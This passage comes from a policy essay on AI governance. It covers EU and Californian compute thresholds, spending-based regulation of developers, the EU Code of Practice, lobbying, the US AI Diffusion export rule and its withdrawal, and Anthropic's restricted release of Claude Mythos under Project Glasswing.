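For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion at a time, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold, whereas counting all its parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time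 in mathematics and coding.

### Why compute has become a weaker proxy

The same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, because researchers find better designs, data and training methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that first appeared in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could appear about 27 months later in one trained with 10²⁵, and the later model could be just as dangerous without crossing either threshold.

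After pretraining, the main training run on huge amounts of text, developers improve models further through post-training. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that post-training once took about 1% of training compute and by mid-2025 took perhaps 10 to 20%. This can push a model over a legal threshold. If pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations and post-training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold. Both the AI Act and SB 53 count post-training, but neither counts the compute a model uses to answer a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it had longer to work on them. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, although it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

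Caputo warned in January 2025 that pretraining might be "hitting a wall", which would leave laws based on scale out of step with the technology. Pretraining has kept improving models since then, so the warning was premature. The argument still works if other methods contribute much of a model's ability, as they now do.

Which computing counts toward a threshold is also open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computing used for the part of a failed run that it has to repeat, or for an experimental technique that achieved nothing. The AI Act's preamble settles another of their questions by including the computing used to generate artificial training data. Different states could settle the rest differently, and a company near a threshold has an incentive to prefer the lowest count.

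A fixed threshold also catches more models as computing gets cheaper, including many far behind the leaders. In 2023 the European line fell on a few rich companies, but by April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months. The leaders are covered wherever the line is, but a smaller company that reaches 10²⁵ three years later takes on duties that the leaders have already built departments to handle. The burden of the rule can therefore shift from incumbents to their challengers without any amendment.

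### Who can move or contest the European line

The Commission can raise the threshold by a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object. *Article 51* of the AI Act says that it "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, so people who wanted lighter rules and people who wanted better-targeted ones agreed that the number was out of date. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, on the November session of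 the Act's independent experts, lists discussions of cyber risk, weapons and loss of control but none of the threshold.

A reasonable argument for delay in updating the limit is that yearly changes would make it harder for a company planning a training run to know which rules will apply. The EU's AI Act also allows exceptions to its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk after considering its tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The provider bears the burden of proof, which a company with a large evaluation team will find easier to meet than a start-up will.

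A separate, much lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 working paper suggested 10²² operations, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). After a public consultation, the final guidelines raised this to 10²³, which freed many small developers from the basic duties. They also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

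That enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand access to models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher of the two sums applies, so every company with a turnover below €500 million faces the same maximum of €15 million, which is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. A provider with €50 million in turnover could in theory lose 30% of it, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

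The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the Commission has to take much on trust. In November 2026 three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. In their letter, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute. The signatories, who are Baptists in Yandle's terms, also make the bootleggers' argument that strict enforcement would benefit European companies.

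### Regulating large developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid most of these difficulties by regulating companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They do not say how strict the duties should be, but list options from simple disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

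Much of their case is that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each well below any compute threshold. A rule that applies to the whole company can cover all of this. The regulator also would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company would report regularly on whatever it has built. American banking law similarly bases duties on the size of the institution, since a bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight.

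They also explain why a law should not wait for a model to show a dangerous ability. If finding such an ability triggered the law, companies would have a reason not to look, and the public depends on those companies for most of what it knows about the risks. A spending test does not discourage them from looking. It should also need fewer revisions, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their products do.

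The proposal is much easier on entrants than a compute threshold. A start-up could train an efficient model above 10²⁶ operations and remain exempt as long as its total spending stayed under $1 billion. For any company the law did cover, a compliance bill of $5 million would be at most half a percent of the research budget that brought it under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to reduce the pressure towards market concentration, and they are probably right, because the costs would fall only on companies that can afford them, and a challenger would not face them until it was spending on the scale of the leaders.

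A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Proponents of such thresholds reply that courts already know how to treat related firms as one, and that with only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, the trick would be obvious. This is less convincing for foreign developers. An American regulator would struggle to audit the research budget of a private company in Hangzhou, whereas anyone can estimate the training compute of an open-weight model from its published size and data.

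Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They suggest spending heavily to protect infrastructure, and warn that restricting who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty. Their proposal therefore suits a period in which the worst risks come from the biggest spenders. When that changes, governments will need another approach for smaller developers, even if they keep the rule for large ones.

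SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers developers based on their models' compute, then sets the extent of their duties based on their revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had themselves described such hybrids as a sensible intermediate step.

### The drafting of the European Code of Practice

The AI Act sets out providers' duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, explains how to meet them. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand people and organisations took part between September 2024 and July 2025. Participants could comment on each of three drafts and attend large meetings. Providers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts.

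Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that the Commission's workshops with providers gave the largest technology companies a better hearing than civil society. The Commission had a reason to hold the workshops, since the providers would have to carry out the measures and knew the most about how they train and test models. It also promised to share the minutes with the other participants, but reading them afterwards is a poor substitute for being there to respond when someone says that a measure cannot work.

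Some provisions became weaker during drafting. Early versions required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third draft moved this risk to a list that companies could choose to consider. AIAL describe the Code as "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. The final text is a little stronger than that suggests. It names only four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control), but it also requires signatories to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for further risks. Critics can show that providers had better access and that the text then moved in a direction many providers wanted. It is harder to establish that the access caused the change, because several governments also wanted lighter rules.

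Much of what remained resembles what the leading laboratories were already doing. The Code's central requirement is a written safety and security framework, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published one before the drafting began. Adopting existing practice is a reasonable way to write a technical code, but it meant that the leaders had already done part of the work of complying. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk that a provider must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The provider must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power. A newcomer with 50 employees may have to hire people for these roles, whereas a company with 5,000 probably has people in similar jobs already. The report does take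 the principle of proportionality into account.

Signing the Code gives companies limited legal protection, because only formal European standards create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament notes that in October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code anyway. Meta refused, saying that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty.

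### Lobbying for weaker rules and lobbying for barriers

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* is the fullest attempt to document corporate influence on AI rules. AIAL identified its 249 cases by coding 100 articles against a list of 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and private meetings to research funding. Team members had collected 25 of the articles themselves and found the other 75 through a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before that discussion, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, which suggests that the categories leave a lot to judgement.

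How the team chose the articles also affects the results. Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles that researchers had collected but in only 3% of the Reuters sample. Lobbying could still be common, since much of it happens in private and a short news report may not mention it. More surprisingly, some of the most frequent mechanisms had little to do with writing new rules. They involved ignoring existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, or interpreting those laws in self-serving ways.

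In 49 of the articles, the team found arguments that served to justify capture and grouped them under 11 headings. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape, followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness. Others were that innovation should come before regulation, that lawmakers do not understand the technology, and that companies can regulate themselves. Nearly all of these are arguments for fewer, later or looser rules, and none is for a strict rule that would keep competitors out.

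This differs from the charge that Stigler or Salop and Scheffman would make. If a company has lobbied for barriers, the remedy is to relax the rule or exempt its rivals, but if it has lobbied to escape requirements that would protect the public, the remedy is to make the rule stricter. Critics who call both "capture" can therefore end up on opposite sides of the same vote. Weak rules may even help entrants, as raising the threshold from 10²² to 10²³ in the European guidelines did. But large companies sometimes seek both barriers and weaker requirements, for instance by lobbying to soften a general duty until it matches their existing practice, so that most of the remaining work falls on their smaller competitors.

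In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that follow the European Code as complying with California's rules. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 the next month. In October David Sacks, who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering. But SB 53 was poorly suited to keeping start-ups out, because it reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic was one of the few above that threshold.

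## The 2025 American rule that sorted countries into three tiers

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations also appeared in an American export control, a legal requirement to get a licence before transferring goods, software or technology to foreign persons. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited exports of advanced AI chips and of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful closed models. Earlier American controls had targeted China and a handful of other countries, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The new rule required a licence for every destination, with exemptions for some.

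The rule gave eighteen allies the best treatment: Canada, Britain, Norway, ten EU members (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland) and, in Asia and the Pacific, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on. For Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, officials were to refuse licences by default, whatever the quantity. China was the main target, but this group also included Haiti and Somalia, which were under embargo for reasons unrelated to AI.

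Every other country fell into a middle tier. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) counts 120 of them, and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* counts about 150. They included Brazil, Morocco, Turkey, Israel, Poland, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to The National (2025). No country in Africa or Latin America made the top tier. India was the only middle-tier member of the Quad, its security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia.

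According to PISM (2025), a Polish foreign-policy institute, the official criteria for the top tier were strong national controls on dual-use technology and policies in line with American security and foreign-policy interests. The regulation itself lists the eighteen countries by name and gives no test for admitting others. PISM found the classification unclear because the top tier left out Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 EU members. All 27 apply the same EU regulation on dual-use exports, so their written rules cannot explain the split, though differences in enforcement might. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that the eighteen had explicitly sided with Washington on China.

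### How many chips a middle-tier country could buy

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some denser chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's text. Dividing the limits in that text by 15,800 gives roughly the number of H100s each route allowed.

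| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country for 2025–27 | 100,000 |
| Approved national company | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company in each country | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
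| Approved global company | 7% of the company's total in any one country, 25% in all of them | Depends on the company |

Every middle-tier country had the same ordinary allocation, equal to about one H100 for every 14 people in Luxembourg and one for every 29,000 in India. Newer chips would have used it up faster, since Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them afterwards. A government could raise its allocation by up to 100% if it gave Washington assurances, whose content the regulation left to negotiation. The list of countries that had done so was empty when the rule came out.

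Companies could get many more chips than countries could. Only companies based in the United States or the eighteen allies could apply for global approval, which let them build data centres anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau. BIS would generally decide a complete application within 30 days and could not add conditions beyond those it had published. American companies with this status had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A company from the middle tier could apply only for national approval, one country at a time. BIS could add requirements for risky locations, and the company's government needed an arrangement with the US government that either side could end. Brookings also found the criteria for global approval unclear.

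An approved data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the standard American agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data. An assessor accredited by the FedRAMP office had to certify it every year. The server areas could not have windows. The owner had to remove advanced Chinese chips and certain Chinese network equipment from its supply chain and report its chips to BIS twice a year. A company with national approval also had to give BIS a list of its customers.

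An approved company still needed further permission to train a closed model above the compute threshold in a middle-tier country, or to rent out computing for a middle-tier company to do so. It could run such a model there, and could fine-tune it with up to 25% of the operations used in the original training. A Brazilian company could therefore have used the leading closed models in an approved data centre in Brazil, but would have needed Washington's permission to train a competing model there.

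### Closed weights and the open-weight exemption

Anyone moving the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more also needed a licence. Officials were to refuse by default if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and the eighteen allies. The requirement also covered models trained abroad on American chips, so an Indian laboratory would have needed American permission to install its own model on a Brazilian customer's servers.

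The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains. The effective threshold therefore rose whenever someone published a stronger open model, whereas raising the European and Californian thresholds requires delegated acts or amendments.

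Under the exemption, a company could publish its best model for anyone to download, including the Chinese army, but it needed a licence to give the same weights privately to a hospital in Kenya. There was some logic to this, since guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. The leading American companies kept their best models closed for commercial reasons anyway, so the rule mostly controlled files that their owners already wanted to protect.

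### The security case

The rule's preamble, in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites American intelligence assessments that advanced AI could support military operations and cyberattacks, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and assist mass surveillance. A control aimed only at China is easy to get around, because a Chinese company can buy chips through an intermediary in a third country or rent computing there. Country limits reduce how much can leak through any one country, and the security conditions make it harder to steal a model from a data centre abroad. The limits also protect against a later change of government, which an audit can't predict.

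These arguments strongly support the security conditions but give weaker support to the limits on quantity. The 7% limit applied to an American company's own data centre even if it met every condition. That limit fits better with a second aim, which officials stated openly. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential not to "offshore this critical technology" and called for the world's AI to run "on American rails". The rule's preamble also quotes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which national security requires the United States to maintain its technological leadership. Under that definition, an American lead is itself a matter of security, so officials did not need to distinguish protecting the public from staying ahead.

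### Who objected, and whether American cloud companies stood to gain

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, and the cloud company Oracle argued that the rule would shrink the market for American firms and let Chinese competitors take it, according to the website Galactik Views. Both had an interest in selling abroad. Microsoft, a likely candidate for global approval, asked the new administration in February 2025 to loosen the limits on the middle tier. Anthropic, which develops closed models, supported the rule in April and wanted a lower limit on orders without a licence. It cited smuggling, but an American developer also benefits when foreign competitors have fewer chips.

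Middle-tier governments complained about their ranking as well as the quantities they were allowed. Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* (2025) reports that on 10 January Poland announced a plan to become a European leader in AI, three days before the rule put it in the middle tier. Galactik Views reports that Israel raised concerns about its technology sector and that the EU also objected.

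Large American cloud companies stood to gain an advantage over their local competitors. A company that owned computing power equal to a million H100s could, with global approval, put the equivalent of 70,000 in Malaysia. All the unapproved buyers there could get about 50,000 under ordinary licences over three years, not counting small orders. Malaysian customers who needed more would probably have had to rent it from an approved company. The security conditions also favoured the biggest American providers, which already had FedRAMP High approval for parts of their business. Salop and Scheffman described a similar effect, in which a standard raises rivals' costs much more than the leaders' own.

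But the same company could put no more than 250,000 of its million H100s in the whole middle tier. For a company that planned to grow mainly in Asia or the Gulf, this limit could easily have outweighed the advantage over local firms. A local company that won national approval could also install up to 320,000 H100s by 2027, more than four times what the American company could put in the same country. The rule therefore favoured American companies with mostly domestic data centres over those with large foreign plans, which fits Oracle's opposition to it. The companies' objections are also some evidence that they did not write the rule for themselves.

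BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, the same day comments were due. The Federal Register (2025) recorded 67 comments.

### Withdrawal by press release

The new administration heard protests from industry and foreign partners, and it had little attachment to the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS promised a "much simpler rule".

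Commerce could not repeal the regulation by press release. The web version of the release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said "initiated". According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in November 2025 whether the release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. GAO, Congress's audit office, decided a year after the release that it was, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). The regulation was still legally in force, and Commerce needed to submit its blanket decision not to enforce it to Congress, which could then have voted that decision down.

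The arrangement left companies unsure which older controls still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to clarify that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences under a 2023 requirement (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, only on 19 November 2026. Five months earlier, the government had used an export order against a model that Anthropic was already running.

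### What governs chip exports now

For much of the period in between, governments and companies negotiated terms case by case. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that licences for the chip makers Nvidia and Cerebras to supply the UAE required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own. The article warns that such terms would double the cost of the hardware, which is an overstatement because the investment may earn a return. Still, a poor country may be unable to afford the matching investment. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called burdensome.

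Even China obtained a route to some advanced chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how officials review such sales. Its conditions include that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and that the sales must not delay American orders. As with India's nuclear waiver, a large market could get an exception that smaller countries had no means of seeking.

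The government has also promoted exports. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose packages of chips, models, applications and security measures for foreign buyers. The government would support the chosen packages with diplomacy and financing. Recipient countries can turn down a package, but American companies design the packages and American officials choose which ones to support.

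The rule of November 2026 closed a gap that had existed since 2009, when BIS decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that exporters now need a licence for chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

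The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them to China. It also restores older licence requirements for other groups of countries. The list of five is narrower than the old middle tier, which included India and Poland. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, subject to reporting by the exporter. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company needs.

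There is a security reason to favour American companies, since American courts can punish an American parent company if its chips disappear. But the Diffusion Rule had offered global approval to companies from eighteen allies, and national approval to companies from the middle tier, if they passed its security checks. BIS could have exempted any company that passed the same checks, wherever it was based. Exempting companies by nationality instead gives American cloud companies a clearer advantage in these five countries than the Diffusion Rule did, without that rule's 7% limit.

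Recipient countries' terms have changed more than their influence over those terms. Most middle-tier countries are better off without a ceiling on their purchases, and a rich government such as the UAE's can bargain. But under the Diffusion Rule, each country could plan around a published quantity that it could expect to receive, and the five countries on the new list have no such figure. They can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027, two months after the licence requirement took effect.

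## A company chooses who may use its model: Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026, but withheld it from general release because it judged the model too good at breaking into software. No export control or compute threshold required this decision. The company chose which organisations could use the model, and they use it under a programme called Project Glasswing to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers get a similar model.

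To break into a system, an attacker needs a flaw in its code (a vulnerability) and a working way to take advantage of it (an exploit). *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Mythos's skill with exploits as a main reason for its limited release. The model could combine several small flaws into a complete attack. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it did this with the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, turning an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

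Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound formidable, but outside tests largely support its account. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model a "step up over previous frontier models". ThePrint's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the model completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take human professionals about 20 hours. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and also found a major advance in exploit development. But the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Organisations with weak defences were probably most at risk.

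### The first partners

Anthropic named eleven outside partners at the launch. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All have their headquarters in the United States, and only the Linux Foundation is a non-profit. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

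Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, the credits would come to up to $2 million each. At the price Anthropic set for later use, $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, $2 million would pay for reading 80 billion tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic said it would publish its own findings within 90 days.

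The selection criteria were vague at first. In April, Anthropic described the partners' systems as a very large part of the world's shared "attack surface", the places where an intruder could get in. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic declined to name the organisations it was adding, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders could not check the estimates.

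A list based on the importance of shared software would probably begin with Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. The choice of JPMorganChase is harder to explain on that basis. An attack on JPMorganChase could do enormous damage, but so could an attack on other large banks that Anthropic did not name.

### The White House objects, then lets the list grow

In mid-April an Anthropic executive said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Six weeks later, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) reported that the only known user outside the United States was still the British government, through its AI Security Institute. Either the banks were still waiting or they had not disclosed that they had access.

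By late April Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the first 50. The White House told the company it opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried that the wrong people might get access to the model. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity to serve more customers as well as the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* attributes this doubt to David Sacks, among others. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

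The government worried about leaks because they could endanger the public, and about capacity because a shortage could delay its own access to the model. Federal agencies wanted to use it. The White House was negotiating terms for them even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

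Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the expansion and no threshold for deciding when to step in. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it would have risked worsening its already bad relationship with the White House. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration and co-author of the proposal to regulate AI companies by their spending, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

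The White House's objection delayed the expansion by about five weeks at most. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new members, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. The company credited several weeks of close collaboration with the US government, among others, but did not say whether officials had approved each organisation or dropped their objection.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. In early May Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with the agency and members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. Anthropic offered ENISA access after European Commission officials visited San Francisco later that month. It was still unclear how much of the EU's own systems Anthropic would be able to see while the agency used the model. ENISA began testing only about three months after the offer, partly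 because a US export order had shut down Anthropic's newest models in June. It received Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but not the later version 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that ENISA had "spent weeks petitioning a private American lab" to see a threat to Europe's own infrastructure.

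### Which countries got access

A person familiar with the June expansion named 14 new countries to the Financial Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, also lists NATO, ENISA, Samsung and the payments network Swift among the new members. The table adds the United States and Britain to the 14 countries and groups all 16 by World Bank income category.

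| Income group | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| High | United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea | 15 |
| Upper-middle | None | 0 |
| Lower-middle | India | 1 |
| Low | None | 0 |

India is the only developing country among them. Anthropic said only that the new members came from "more than 15 countries", so the list may be missing a few. Twelve of the 14 new countries had been in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, and India and Switzerland had been in the middle tier. Anthropic was free to choose its own partners, but its choices largely matched how American officials had ranked countries for chip exports.

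The figure of 100 million people may be part of the explanation. South Korea has only about 52 million people, but Samsung can reach the figure because it sells all over the world. A power company or payment system that serves everyone in Kenya would still fall short, however badly an attack on it would hurt the country. The figure doesn't explain why Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are missing from the list, since each has well over 100 million people. Alliances probably mattered too. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he was keen for allied governments to use the technology to defend democracies under attack.

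India negotiated with both Washington and Anthropic, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. Before the June announcement, the Indian technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were already testing their software against Mythos in a secure environment, Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reports. Infosys wanted to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software. Those patches could help banks in countries without access to Mythos.

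### Complaints from outside

Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that, ten days after the launch, three large Indian payment companies, One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs, were pressing Anthropic to let them use the model to test their own systems. India's finance minister called the threat "unprecedented" and summoned the heads of the banks. Kazim Rizvi, founder of the Indian think tank The Dialogue, told ThePrint that the exclusion of Indian industry was "a security and sovereignty concern". He feared that a model like Mythos could combine unremarkable flaws in Aadhaar, the national identity system, with others in the systems that share people's financial data.

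Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reports that Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access to Mythos to avoid "competitive distortions". A bank that can find its own flaws sooner will probably suffer fewer breaches than its competitors and spend less on repairing the damage. The model also helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

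The Indonesian commentator Tuhu Nugraha goes further in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, distinguishing unequal preparedness from unequal authorship. Developing countries get less warning of new capabilities and less time to prepare, and they have little say in what counts as harm or where to set a threshold. Access for a few more companies would improve preparedness but not authorship. Nugraha therefore proposes that developing countries bargain together for access to testing and run a shared early-warning system.

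Some officials thought the alarm was excessive. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. Anthropic likewise said that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Organisations outside the programme were at a disadvantage, but they could still use public models to find and repair many flaws.

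### A head start for defenders

The company's main argument for a short list is that nobody, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to stop the public from misusing such a model. In June it expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without such safeguards. Defenders of the most important software could repair the worst flaws before then if they got the model first, whereas a general release would have given attackers access at the same time.

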